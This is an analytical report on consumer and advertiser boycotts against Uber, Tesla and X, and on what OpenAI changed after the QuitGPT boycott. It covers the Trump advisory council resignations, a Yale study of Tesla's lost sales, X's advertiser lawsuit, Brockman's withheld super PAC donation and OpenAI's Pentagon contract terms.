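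Uber was also unusually vulnerable to a boycott. HKS Student Review, a student publication at Harvard's Kennedy School, noted that Uber and Lyft had nearly interchangeable products and were competing fiercely for market share. It concluded that the resignation was good business for Uber and that the lesson might not apply to other boycotts. OpenAI also has close rivals, but Kalanick only had to give up an unpaid advisory role.

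### The council members who stayed

The council's other members provide a rough test of what would have happened without the boycott. They faced the same travel ban, planned meeting and letters from Color of Change, but none of their companies lost customers that week on a scale close to Uber's, and no other member resigned over the ban.

Disney's chief executive, Bob Iger, said he would miss the February meeting because of a Disney board meeting. Elon Musk attended and said he would object to the ban there. According to Evertiq's *CEOs leave Trump's Advisory Councils*, both men left after Trump announced in June that he was withdrawing from the Paris climate agreement. PepsiCo's chief executive, Indra Nooyi, stayed until August, although Color of Change had singled her out and PepsiCo's customers can easily switch to another soda.

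The council ended in August, after Trump blamed "all sides" for the violence at a white supremacist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia. Merck's chief executive, Ken Frazier, resigned from a separate manufacturing council on August 14, and more executives followed. On August 16 the members of the Strategic and Policy Forum decided to disband, but before they announced it, Trump said he was ending both councils. Neither council had met in months, according to PE Hub.

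This comparison supports the boycotters' claim, since the first member to leave was the one whose company was losing customers. But Uber is only one company, and it differed from the others in that it depended on thousands of immigrant drivers and had a worse reputation than most. Executives at companies such as IBM and BlackRock also had less to fear from consumers, because few people buy directly from them.

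The later departures also show that executives would leave without a mass boycott if Trump did something they could not defend. If Kalanick had stayed in February, he might have left in June with Musk and Iger. He lost his job as Uber's chief executive that month and would have had little claim to a seat afterward. The boycott probably brought his departure forward by about five months at most, but those months included the council's first meeting, when his presence would have mattered most to Trump and the protesters.

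DeleteUber had less effect on the other companies on the council. Chief Executive's *Will Uber’s Kalanick be the First and Last CEO to Quit* asked at the time whether anyone would follow Kalanick, and for four months no other member did. Brandi Collins, Color of Change's campaign director, complained in August that the members who stayed had shown no sign of changing Trump's behavior.

### Uber's giving to Trump in 2024

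Kalanick never returned to the council, but in December 2024 Uber and his successor as chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, each gave $1 million to the fund for Trump's second inauguration. It was Khosrowshahi's largest political donation ever, according to the Washington Examiner's *Uber and CEO latest tech company to contribute to Trump’s inauguration*. Khosrowshahi, who was born in Tehran, had strongly criticized the 2017 travel ban, as The Daily Beast's *Uber and Its CEO Donate $2 Million to Donald Trump’s Inauguration* noted.

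Uber had ties to Kamala Harris's losing campaign to make up for. Its chief legal officer, Tony West, is her brother-in-law and had taken a leave of absence during her presidential campaign, according to Political Wire's *Uber and Its CEO Give $1 Million to Trump Inauguration* (2024). Many other companies also donated to the inauguration. The inaugural committee raised more than $245 million, according to Skift's *Travel Companies Were Big Donors to Trump’s Inauguration*. NOTUS's *These Corporations Fought Trump in His First Term* used Uber as its first example of a company that had criticized Trump and later helped pay for his inauguration.

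In its 2019 prospectus, Uber listed "perceived political or geopolitical affiliations" among the reasons people might stop using it, and warned that revenue would fall if another campaign like DeleteUber occurred. But it also warned of a much larger danger from government, that it would have to change its business model fundamentally if courts or lawmakers classified its drivers as employees. It expected to pay between $146 million and $170 million just to settle most of the 60,000 or so individual claims from drivers over their classification. Compared with such sums, $1 million for a president's goodwill is a small expense, even at the risk of losing some riders.

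The inaugural gifts did not break any promise, since Kalanick had given up one advisory role and Uber had never agreed to avoid Trump. QuitGPT's organizers went further and demanded that OpenAI's executives end all donations to Trump. That demand would rule out gifts like Uber's, but it is harder to meet than a request to leave a council.

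## Whether losing customers and advertisers changed Elon Musk's politics

Travis Kalanick gave up an advisory seat within a week of losing a small share of Uber's riders. Elon Musk lost far more business over his politics, and for much longer. Advertisers began leaving Twitter (now X) when he bought it in October 2022, and protesters picketed Tesla's showrooms in early 2025 over his work for President Trump. Musk left the government that May. But in the 2026 midterms he gave $486 million, nearly $200 million more than in 2024, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026).

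### The Tesla Takedown protests

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, Musk became the effective head of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which drove mass layoffs of federal workers and helped shut down the foreign aid agency USAID. The Tesla Takedown campaign began the next month. The filmmaker Alex Winter and the sociologist Joan Donovan helped draw attention to the first protests, and organizers asked people to sell their Teslas and Tesla shares and to picket the company's showrooms. They aimed to reduce Musk's political influence by hurting him financially, rather than to win a concession from Tesla.

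On March 29 thousands of people gathered at Tesla sites in North America, Europe and Australasia, in more than 250 cities by the organizers' count. Some vandalized Tesla cars and showrooms, and Trump said he would classify the vandals as domestic terrorists. He had Teslas parked outside the White House and promised to buy one, much as he had posed with Goya products in 2020. But a Tesla buycott was harder to join, because a car costs thousands of times as much as a can of Goya beans and Republicans were already less interested in electric cars.

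Selling a Tesla also hurts Tesla less than canceling a subscription hurts the company that provides it. Tesla already has the owner's money, and someone else will drive the car. Tesla loses sales only if the seller would have bought another Tesla, or if buyers choose cheap used Teslas over new ones. People who chose another brand for their next car hurt Tesla more, and many seem to have made that choice well before the protests.

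### How the Yale study estimated lost sales

*The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by four Yale economists, estimates how many more cars Tesla would have sold in the United States without Musk's politics. The economists used monthly counts, from March 2020 to April 2025, of new electric and hybrid vehicles registered in each county. They divided the number of new Teslas by the number of vehicles already registered in the county. They measured each county's politics by averaging the Democratic share of its two-party vote in 2020 and 2024.

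Their model splits a person's chance of buying a Tesla into two parts. For a Democrat the chance is m_D + e_D, where m_D covers ordinary reasons, such as price or concern about the climate, and e_D is the response to Musk. For a Republican it is m_R + e_R. The economists set both responses to zero until October 2022, when Musk completed his purchase of Twitter. After that month, the gap between Democratic and Republican buyers changes by

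(Δm_D − Δm_R) + (Δe_D − Δe_R),

where Δ means the change since October 2022. Registrations reveal only the total. To find the part due to Musk, the economists had to estimate what the ordinary reasons would have done on their own.

Those reasons may not have affected both parties equally. Before October 2022, Tesla purchases were growing faster in Democratic counties than in Republican ones, but that trend reversed soon afterward.

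Gillingham and colleagues therefore tried extending the earlier trend in a straight line. Their estimates can be illustrated with two hypothetical counties, one where everyone votes Democratic and one where everyone votes Republican. Until October 2022, the Democratic county's lead in monthly Tesla purchases grew each month by about 0.15 cars per 10,000 vehicles. After that, it shrank by about 0.05 a month. The economists attributed the full difference between those rates, about 0.2 cars a month, to Musk. Because the difference accumulates, after 30 months the Democratic county would be buying nearly six fewer Teslas per 10,000 vehicles each month than if the earlier trend had continued.

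The same calculation for other companies' electric and hybrid cars showed a gain almost exactly as large as Tesla's loss. Nearly everyone who decided against a Tesla seems to have bought one of those cars instead.

To check their result without fitting a straight line, the economists subtracted sales of other electric and hybrid cars from Tesla sales in each county. If Democrats are just becoming keener on cleaner cars, both numbers rise and the difference stays about the same. When someone buys a rival's car instead of a Tesla, Tesla sales fall by one and rival sales rise by one, so the difference changes by two. The economists halved their result to correct for this.

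| Estimate for October 2022 to April 2025 | Straight-line trend | Comparison with rival cars |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla sales lost | 1.02 million | 1.26 million |
| Lost sales as a share of actual Tesla sales | 67% | 83% |
| Sales gained by other carmakers | 1.00 million | 1.26 million |
| Gain as a share of their electric and hybrid sales | 17% | 22% |

The estimated effect grew over time. The economists calculated that without it, Tesla's monthly sales would have been about 150 percent higher by the first quarter of 2025.

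### Why a million lost sales is probably too high

Tesla sold about 1.5 million cars in the United States over those 30 months, or roughly 600,000 a year. The estimates imply that without Musk's politics it would have sold between 1 million and 1.1 million a year. Industry analysts were skeptical, according to Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025), because Tesla sold only about 671,000 cars in the country in 2023, its best year. Kenneth Gillingham, one of the economists, replied that Tesla could have built the additional cars, but that doesn't mean enough people would have bought them.

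The paper's result for California is even harder to believe. The state would have had about 139,700 more zero-emission vehicle sales in the first quarter of 2025, nearly all of them Teslas by the paper's reasoning. Tesla registered about 42,000 cars there that quarter, so its sales would have had to be more than four times as high.

One likely source of error is competition. Suppose new electric models from Chevrolet, Honda and others had taken 20 percent of Tesla's sales everywhere, for reasons unrelated to politics. A Democratic county that had been buying ten Teslas per 10,000 vehicles would lose two of those sales, while a Republican county that had been buying two would lose 0.4. The method would count this difference as an effect of Musk's politics. Checking the trends before October 2022 cannot rule this out, because many rival models arrived later.

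Early enthusiasm could cause a similar error. Democratic counties bought more Teslas at first, so they may have been the first to run short of new buyers.

Because the paper's method measures only the difference between the parties, it also has to assume that Musk's politics did not affect Republicans' purchases at all. To test this assumption, the economists used a YouGov poll from March 2025. Among people who had voted Democratic, 71 percent said Musk was at least part of the reason they did not have or want a Tesla, and 2 percent said he was a reason they did. Among Republican voters, 7 percent said he put them off and 3 percent said he attracted them. (The paper's text reverses the Republican result, but its calculation uses the correct figures.) Depending on how the economists treated these answers, the main estimate was 8 percent too low or 5 percent too high. The assumption about Republicans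 is therefore a much smaller source of doubt than competition.

Tesla very likely lost a large number of American buyers because of Musk's politics, though perhaps far fewer than a million. In NBC's polls, the share of Democrats with a negative view of Musk rose from 28 percent in August 2021 to 92 percent in March 2025. Tesla's decline in Democratic counties also seemed to speed up in late 2024, when Musk was campaigning with Trump, and aging car models do not easily explain that timing.

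The study does not show how many of those buyers the boycott persuaded. Its data end in April 2025, less than three months after Tesla Takedown began, and most of the estimated loss came earlier. People can stop wanting a Tesla because they dislike its chief executive, without hearing of a campaign. To isolate the protests' effect, researchers would have to compare later sales near showrooms that drew large crowds with sales near similar showrooms that did not.

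### Tesla's sales after the protests

Tesla's worldwide deliveries fell in 2025 for the second year in a row, but several other things were also affecting them.

| Quarter | Deliveries | Change over a year | Other influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 336,681 | −13.0% | Factories lost weeks of production switching to a new Model Y |
| April–June 2025 | 384,122 | −13.5% | Stronger competition in China and Europe |
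| July–September 2025 | 497,099 | +7.4% | Americans hurried to buy before a $7,500 federal tax credit ended |
| October–December 2025 | 418,227 | −15.6% | The tax credit was gone |
| July–September 2026 | 486,532 | −2.1% | European sales recovered |

The 2.1 percent drop in deliveries in the third quarter of 2026 looks worse than it was, because the tax credit had made the same quarter of 2025 Tesla's best ever. Tesla delivered 486,532 vehicles, while analysts had expected about 462,000 (Lambert, *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2026 deliveries slip 2% to 486,532, but beat estimates*, 2026). Strong sales in Europe made up for weaker demand in the United States and China (Fox Business, *Tesla posts stronger-than-expected quarterly deliveries*, 2026).

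Chinese competition can explain much of Tesla's trouble abroad but little of it in the United States. BYD, a Chinese company, overtook Tesla in 2025 as the world's largest seller of fully electric cars, but a 100 percent US tariff keeps Chinese electric cars almost entirely out of the American market. The Yale study covers only the United States, so Chinese competition is less likely to distort its findings. Tesla's aging models are a problem in every market. The Model 3 and Model Y, which date from 2017 and 2020, made up 98 percent of deliveries that quarter, according to Tesla (2026).

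Tesla's sales recovery in Europe is hard to reconcile with the view that its sales follow Musk's politics, since he was giving record sums to Republicans in the same months. Europeans may care less about American campaign donations than about his actions in Europe, where he had backed the far-right party Alternative for Germany in early 2025. Many may also have been angry for a while, then stopped thinking about him when they shopped for a car.

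Tesla's net income fell 43 percent to $787 million in the third quarter of 2026, while its car revenue fell only 3 percent, according to Xinhua's *Tesla's Q3 net profit falls 43 pct* (2026). Tesla attributed the drop in profit mainly to spending on AI and research, higher stock-based pay and lower income from selling emissions credits to other carmakers, so boycotters can't take credit for most of it.

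### Where X's users went

Musk's purchase of Twitter gave users a different reason to leave. He laid off much of the staff, loosened the rules on what people could post and let many banned accounts return. But leaving X is harder than leaving ChatGPT, because someone who moves loses touch with everyone who stays. The tipping-point experiment that Romero applied to ChatGPT fits a social network better, because each departure gives others more reason to go.

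X never reached such a tipping point. People left in waves after particular events and spread across several services. Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, grew from about 300,000 monthly users in October 2022 to 2.5 million by the end of the year, then fell to about 1.4 million within a few months. Threads, which Meta launched in July 2023, had 100 million sign-ups in five days. Many of those people soon lost interest, but by August 2025 it had more than 400 million monthly users, most of whom had probably come from Instagram rather than X.

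Bluesky's largest wave of new users followed Trump's election in November 2024. The service grew from about 13 million accounts to 20 million in two weeks and passed 30 million by early February. Similarweb, a web traffic firm, estimated that more than 115,000 Americans deactivated their X accounts through X's website on the day after the election, the most in a day since Musk took over. That was also X's busiest day of the year on the web.

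Outsiders cannot say how many people X has lost overall, because X stopped publishing a number comparable to Twitter's last report of about 238 million daily users, in the summer of 2022. In March 2026, documents for the stock market listing of SpaceX, X's current owner, reported about 550 million users, up from 520 million three months earlier, according to Social Media Today. X had been claiming 600 million for two years. Even if that claim was inflated, hundreds of millions of people still use the service.

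### The advertisers who left

Advertisers could leave Twitter more easily than users because they could buy the same audience elsewhere. General Motors paused its advertising the day after Musk took over, and Volkswagen, Pfizer and General Mills followed within a week. Many advertisers feared that their ads would appear beside offensive posts, so they paused partly for business reasons rather than to protest Musk's views.

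The next large group of advertisers left in November 2023, after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post and the watchdog group Media Matters reported that ads were running next to pro-Nazi content. IBM, Apple, Disney and Comcast suspended their spending. Later that month Musk apologized, calling his own post one of the most foolish things he had ever written, but this was not a concession as this report uses the term. He also accused the advertisers of blackmail and told them, with an obscenity, to go away.

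In 2021, the last full year before Elon Musk bought it, Twitter made about $4.5 billion from advertising. According to Engadget's *The SpaceX IPO plans are now public*, SpaceX's filing shows that X's advertising revenue fell by $595 million in 2024, which the company attributed to lost advertising partners. It rose by $116 million in 2025. Techdirt's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Shows Elon’s Twitter ‘Business Genius’ Was A Fantasy* put the total loss since Musk's purchase at around $2 billion. The 2025 gain therefore restored about a fifth of the money lost in 2024 and 6 percent of the total loss.

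This is a far larger loss, relative to the business, than any QuitGPT has claimed. It is also much larger than Facebook's loss when advertisers paused spending in 2020, partly because Twitter depended on big brands. Subscriptions have not made up for Twitter's loss, although Semafor noted that they have grown faster than advertising. Musk had told investors to expect 69 million subscribers to Twitter's paid service by 2025, but in March 2026 X reported about 6.3 million.

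Musk responded to the lost revenue by hiring Linda Yaccarino, an advertising executive from NBCUniversal, to run X in 2023. The company also introduced tools to keep ads away from offensive posts. These changes addressed brands' practical worry about where their ads appeared, but didn't limit what Musk posted or whom he supported.

### X sues its former customers

In August 2024 X sued the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), a trade group, and several of its members. The WFA ran the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), which set common standards for which content advertisers should avoid. X claimed that companies had used these standards to organize an illegal boycott and withhold billions of dollars. The WFA shut GARM down within days. The Next Web's *Judge throws out Musk’s advertising boycott lawsuit against X’s former sponsors* reports that X later added more companies to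 the suit, including Nestlé, Lego and Shell.

Judge Jane Boyle dismissed X's lawsuit over the advertiser boycott on March 26, 2026. "X has not stated an antitrust injury," she wrote, according to MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit*. Antitrust law protects competition, so a company has to show more than lost business. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026) reported that Boyle ruled X had not shown this, even if its revenue had fallen or it had been forced to cut its prices.

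X and the WFA settled in July and said they were resetting their relationship (Holt, 2026, *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute*). X continued its case against ten advertisers on appeal, calling their conduct "an unusually brazen group boycott" (MediaPost, 2026, *Musk Urges Court To Revive 'Brazen' Suit Against 10 Advertisers*). The Justice Department took X's side in August (MediaPost, 2026, *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers*). In November the advertisers asked the appeals court to uphold the dismissal, arguing that X had sued only because it lost customers to competitors (Law360, *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*).

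Even an unsuccessful lawsuit can discourage a boycott, because defending against it costs money and attracts attention. According to press reports in 2025, several companies bought advertising on X after X threatened to sue them. Musk was also close to the president at the time, so part of the $116 million recovery may have come from advertisers who feared his influence. Those companies would have been rewarding the political conduct that had driven others away.

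### What the Federal Trade Commission forbids

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had more success than X in limiting advertisers' boycotts. It dealt with the agencies that buy advertising for many companies. In 2025 two of the largest, Omnicom and IPG, agreed not to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political views, in exchange for the commission's approval of their $13 billion merger. In April 2026 the FTC and eight states accused three more agencies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, of colluding through groups such as GARM to keep advertising off sites they considered sources of misinformation. The agencies settled without admitting or denying wrongdoing, according to Campaign Asia's *FTC settles alleged boycott and ‘unlawful collusion’ between WPP, Publicis and Dentsu*. Once Havas accepted similar terms, FTC orders covered all six of the industry's largest agencies.

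The orders bar the agencies from agreeing on common standards or using their own political criteria to restrict advertising. Each advertiser can still decide where to spend its money, so Ford can tell its agency to avoid X. The FTC's proposed order for Omnicom, for example, exempts discussions between the agency and a client about that client's own spending.

But a shared standard had made leaving easy, because dozens of brands could avoid the same sites without any of them standing out or having to justify the decision. Now each company has to choose alone and may attract Musk's attention, which brings back the collective action problem. Elise Phillips of the technology policy group Public Knowledge objected in MediaPost's *FTC Gives Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological Restrictions* (2025) that the Omnicom order "inserts the government into decisions" about which outlets deserve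 advertising.

None of this applies to people who sell a Tesla or cancel ChatGPT. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects nonviolent political boycotts, in a case about Black residents of Mississippi who had stopped buying from white merchants. Competing companies have much less protection when they agree to boycott someone.

### What Musk did after each loss

If lost business restrained Musk, he should have become less political after each wave of departures. Mostly he became more so.

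| Period | Business lost | Musk's conduct afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Major brands paused advertising on Twitter | Threatened to name and shame the advertisers |
| November 2023 | IBM, Apple, Disney and others left X | Apologized for one post, insulted the advertisers and sued Media Matters |
| 2024 | X's advertising revenue fell by $595 million | Endorsed Trump in July and gave nearly $300 million in that election |
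| January–March 2025 | Tesla's deliveries fell 13% and its share price halved from its December peak | Cut back his government work and left in May |
| 2026 | US demand for Teslas weakened | Gave $486 million in the midterms |

The exception came on May 20, 2025, the week before Musk left the government, when he said that he would do "a lot less" political spending in the future and had done enough. He added that he would spend again if he saw a reason to. He then fell out with Trump over a spending bill, but less than six weeks after the May 20 statement he gave $5 million each to MAGA Inc. and the main Republican super PACs for the House and Senate. In July he announced a new political party, which he soon abandoned.

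He then went back to supporting Republicans, on a larger scale than before. *How Elon Musk Learned to Love Political Spending Again* (de Guzman, 2026) reported that he had spent about $366 million on the midterms by mid-October 2026, $276 million of it since July. ABC News' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026) reported that the money was meant to save Republican majorities in the House and Senate. He spent another $41 million in the final days, but Democrats won control of Congress.

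Musk's political style did change. In 2024 and early 2025 he appeared at rallies, and in Wisconsin he handed out million-dollar checks to voters before a state supreme court election. In 2026 he kept a lower public profile, as Lim (2026) described in *Elon Musk goes big on 2026 elections, but not from center stage*, while making a gift to the Republicans' Senate super PAC that may have been the largest in American history. This resembles McDonnell and Werner's finding that after a boycott, political activity shifts to forms that voters are less likely to notice.

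Tesla's losses are one possible reason Musk lowered his political profile. But the candidate he backed in Wisconsin lost by ten points in April 2025, which gave Republicans a reason to want his money more than his public involvement. Either way, customers who wanted him to stop funding Republicans did not get what they wanted.

### Whether Tesla's losses hastened his departure from government

The official explanation for Musk's departure from government was that his allotted time had run out. He was a special government employee, a temporary status that lets people keep their outside jobs but limits them to 130 days of service in any 365-day period. If every day from Trump's inauguration on January 20 is counted, the 130th was May 29. Musk announced on May 28 that his scheduled time was coming to an end, and he appeared with Trump for a farewell on May 30.

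However, the limit did not force Musk to leave that week in May. On April 22 he had told investors that he would cut his DOGE work sharply from May and then spend a day or two a week on it for as long as Trump wanted. Even if he had worked every day through April 30, he would have used 101 days and had 29 left. That was too few to stay full time for long, but enough to last until August at two days a week or until November at one.

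The case for Tesla's influence rests on that April announcement, which Musk made to investors on the call where Tesla reported that its quarterly profit had fallen 71 percent. Investors had been pleading with him since the start of the year to step back from DOGE and pay attention to the company, according to Fortune (2025), and the share price rose the day after the call. Tesla's condition probably played some part in his decision.

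Musk had other reasons to leave the government. He had argued with several cabinet members, DOGE had found only a small part of the $2 trillion in savings he had once promised, and the Wisconsin defeat had made him look like a political liability. He disliked Trump's spending bill, and criticized it in a television interview released the day before he announced his exit. The press had reported in early April that Trump had told people Musk would soon step back.

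Tesla's losses therefore probably hastened the cut in Musk's hours at DOGE at the start of May, and may have made it easier for him to leave altogether a few weeks later. They are unlikely to have shortened his full-time service by more than a month, because the law would have ended it by about May 29. The Uber boycott may have had a larger effect, bringing forward Kalanick's departure from Trump's council by several months. Still, the Tesla protesters wanted Musk out of DOGE, since running it gave him direct power over the government that donations do not.

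It is harder to judge how much the protests contributed to this. Investors worried about falling sales, an absent chief executive and damage to the brand. Tesla Takedown kept the brand damage in the news for weeks, so its publicity may have mattered more to investors than the sales it prevented.

### Why customers have little hold over Musk

At most companies, a chief executive who drove away this many customers would have to answer to the board or shareholders. Musk bought Twitter outright and took it off the stock market, so no outside shareholders could vote him out. In 2025 he merged X into his AI company, xAI, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026. SpaceX has since gone public, but it told investors in its draft prospectus that it would be a "controlled company" (SpaceX). Under Nasdaq's rules, that means one person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors, and the company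 can skip some of the usual requirements for an independent board.

Musk does not hold a majority of Tesla's shares, so other shareholders could have punished him. In November 2025 shareholders instead approved a new pay package for him, worth up to $1 trillion if he meets its conditions, with more than three-quarters of the votes cast. The directors had told shareholders they had received assurances that his political involvement would wind down, but the package did not require him to reduce it. A year later he had made the largest midterm donations on record.

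Shareholders had little reason to object, because Tesla's share price had recovered. It reached a new high in December 2025, even though deliveries fell by about 9 percent that year. Investors valued the company largely for the driverless taxis and robots it hoped to sell. Galloway's theory that boycotters can frighten executives through the stock market works only if investors care about the sales a boycott can reduce.

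Lost sales also cost Musk little compared with his wealth. If Tesla did lose a million sales at $40,000 each, at a gross margin of 18 percent, it would have lost about $7 billion in gross profit over two and a half years. Musk owned around 13 percent of the company, so his share would have been a little under $1 billion. ABC News described him in October 2026 as a trillionaire. His $486 million in midterm donations would be about 0.05 percent of a trillion dollars, the same proportion as $97 for someone worth $200,000.

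Much of his income now comes from customers who are not boycotting him. SpaceX's AI business, which includes X, nearly tripled its revenue to $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, helped by computing leases, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity through May 2029, though either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. At that rate, two weeks of payments roughly match the advertising revenue X lost in 2024. Some of what QuitGPT's supporters pay Anthropic for Claude may therefore end up with Musk.

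Governments have more influence over Musk than customers and advertisers do. The US government provides about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue. In June 2025, when Musk and Trump were insulting each other in public, Trump suggested canceling his companies' contracts, and Tesla's shares fell 14 percent in a day. Within a week, Musk wrote that he regretted some of his posts about the president.

Brazil is an even clearer example. In 2024 its supreme court ordered X to suspend several accounts, and Musk publicly refused. Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) recounts that the court had X blocked nationwide and froze the assets of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. The authorities eventually seized $3.3 million from the two companies. X then suspended the accounts, paid its fines and appointed a legal representative, and Brazil lifted the ban less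 than six weeks after it began. The amount seized was far less than advertisers had withheld, but advertisers could not block X in a country or seize money from Musk's other companies.

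## What OpenAI changed and what it did not

Musk's companies lost customers for years while his political giving grew. OpenAI lost a much smaller share of its customers, yet its president withheld a $25 million donation, and the company changed part of a military contract three days after announcing it. Neither step met QuitGPT's February request that OpenAI's executives promise to stop funding Trump, Republicans and the AI industry's super PAC.

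| Demand | When QuitGPT made it | Conduct by early December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| End donations to Trump | February | No reported gift in 2026, but no commitment | Not met |
| End donations to Republicans | February, dropped by May | No commitment | Not met |
| End donations to industry super PACs | February | Brockman withheld $25 million and told staff he had no plans to give more | Partly met |
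| Refuse mass surveillance of Americans | By May | Contract has barred "intentional" domestic surveillance since March | Partly met, in disputed wording |
| Refuse lethal autonomous weapons | By May | Contract bars them only where law or policy requires human control | No change since February |
| Let others verify the changes | By May | OpenAI published excerpts of the contract | Not met |

### The missing $25 million

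When QuitGPT began, the Brockmans had given the super PAC Leading the Future half of the $50 million it had announced. Wired, as quoted on Ftrain, reported that they had pledged another $25 million in 2026, citing a person with direct knowledge of the pledge. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the super PAC told the New York Times in February that the money would come in the first quarter. It did not come in the first or second quarter.

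About June 11, Brockman sent OpenAI's staff a Slack message about the super PAC. He wrote that he felt "terrible" that it kept reflecting on the company and distracting people there, and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time." He never announced this publicly. Outsiders learned of it on September 30, when the Times published parts of the message.

Brockman's decision to withhold money partly met QuitGPT's demand, which covered the super PAC and was addressed to OpenAI's executives as individuals. But the words "at this time" leave him free to give again next year. The super PAC also had other donors, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which gave $50 million. In June the Tech Oversight Project estimated that the super PAC had raised $75 million in total, and the amount Brockman withheld equaled a third of that.

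### Donations to MAGA Inc. and by other executives

There is no sign that the Brockmans gave more to MAGA Inc. in 2026. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported in August that the couple had given the two super PAC networks a combined $50 million, the same total as at the end of 2025. *Does ChatGPT Donate to Trump?*, a page that the trade publication Everything PR News updated on November 16, also lists only the 2025 gifts.

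Neither source is a full audit, so both could have missed a smaller gift in late summer or early fall. But MAGA Inc. could not have received a second $25 million gift at the end of the campaign, because its *FEC Form 3X* (2026), a report to the Federal Election Commission, lists total receipts of $9.9 million from October 15 to November 23.

Even so, a year without a gift falls short of the commitment QuitGPT asked for. Brockman's June message concerned Leading the Future, and he has made no public promise about Trump. The earlier money has also been spent. MAGA Inc. began 2026 with $304.4 million, raised another $170.3 million and had $3.5 million left on November 23. PaidForPolitics' *Who funds MAGA INC.?* puts the group's spending against James Talarico, the Democrat who won the Senate race in Texas, at $30.1 million.

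Less is known about OpenAI's other executives. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) lists Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Anthropic among the donors who together gave more than $180 million to the industry's super PACs and to nonprofits that do not disclose their donors. This combined total does not show how much Altman gave or whether he gave it after the boycott began.

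Including OpenAI in that list conflicts with the company's account. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote in a February memo to staff that OpenAI would not fund super PACs. He told CNN that the policy also covered political nonprofits and that the company wanted to keep control of its political spending (Gold, *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*). A spokesperson for Leading the Future told Transformer that neither the super PAC nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. That makes it more likely that Nathan Leamer's text message, which named OpenAI as a funder, was loosely worded.

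The February memo was not a concession to QuitGPT either. Lehane wrote it the week Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favors AI regulation, to explain why OpenAI would not do the same.

### How employees put pressure on Brockman

The best evidence suggests that Brockman stopped giving because of his own staff. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) drew on internal Slack messages. Staff had questioned Lehane about the super PAC at a meeting in May. On June 1, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed employees a preview of the statement distancing the company from Leading the Future. Brockman sent his message ten days later.

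OpenAI employees also spent their own money against the super PAC Leading the Future. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that the biggest political donors on OpenAI's staff had given hundreds of thousands of dollars to Alex Bores, the New York legislator whom the super PAC was trying to defeat, and to groups supporting him. Two of them gave a combined $205,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, and a technical employee gave $200,000 to another group, Dream NYC. Leading the Future spent $6 million against Bores, about 15 times as much as those gifts combined. The employees' donations made the disagreement inside OpenAI public.

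QuitGPT's supporters can point out that the donation was late well before June. The super PAC had expected it by the end of March, and the worst weeks of the boycott came between that forecast and the end of March. If the Brockmans were already hesitating in March, angry customers may have been one reason. But the only evidence of a deadline is the super PAC's own forecast, and donors can pay late for many reasons. Guardrails Alliance said pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had caused the reversal. It had an interest in saying so, since it was competing with Leading the Future and raising money from OpenAI's staff.

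Brockman may also have had doubts about how the super PAC, Leading the Future, was using his money. In a May interview he said that he did not agree with all of its spending decisions, and Lehane had told reporters that he disliked some of its tactics. OpenAI's own policy was moving further from the super PAC's. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and said it would keep supporting state AI safety laws until Congress acted. Leading the Future had been campaigning against Bores, who wrote such a law. QuitGPT had never asked OpenAI to take these positions.

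Employees probably mattered most, because Brockman wrote to them and said he was concerned about the distraction to them. The boycott may have added to their discomfort, as DeleteUber probably did at Uber, but no public evidence shows that lost subscriptions affected the donation.

### The résumé tool at ICE

There is no public sign that ICE stopped using the résumé tool built on GPT-4 or that OpenAI tried to withdraw its model. OpenAI and ICE have not announced a change to any contract they may have had. Even if another supplier built the tool, OpenAI could have changed its customer rules to exclude immigration enforcement, but it has not announced such a rule.

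Before QuitGPT existed, some OpenAI employees wanted the industry to take a stand on ICE. *OpenAI's president is a Trump mega-donor* reported that they signed a letter from technology workers after the shootings in Minneapolis. But the pressure on this point seems to have faded, and QuitGPT never made the tool a condition for ending the boycott.

The Department of Homeland Security updates its inventory of AI uses about once a year, so the next edition should show whether the tool is still running. If it isn't, that alone would not be evidence of a concession, since ICE or its supplier may have replaced GPT-4, which dates from 2023, with a newer, better model.

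### The Pentagon contract before and after the amendment

OpenAI's clearest change was to its agreement with the Pentagon, which it reached on February 27, after the boycott had begun. It published some of the terms the next day and announced an amendment on March 2. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives both versions (the Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense).

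| Subject | Terms published February 28 | Terms after March 2 |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | "All lawful purposes" | No change |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information | Also no intentional domestic surveillance |
| Personal data bought from companies | No mention | Included in the ban on deliberate surveillance |
| Military intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA) | No stated exclusion | Pentagon "affirmed" that they will not use the service |
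| Autonomous weapons | Barred where law or policy requires human control | No change |

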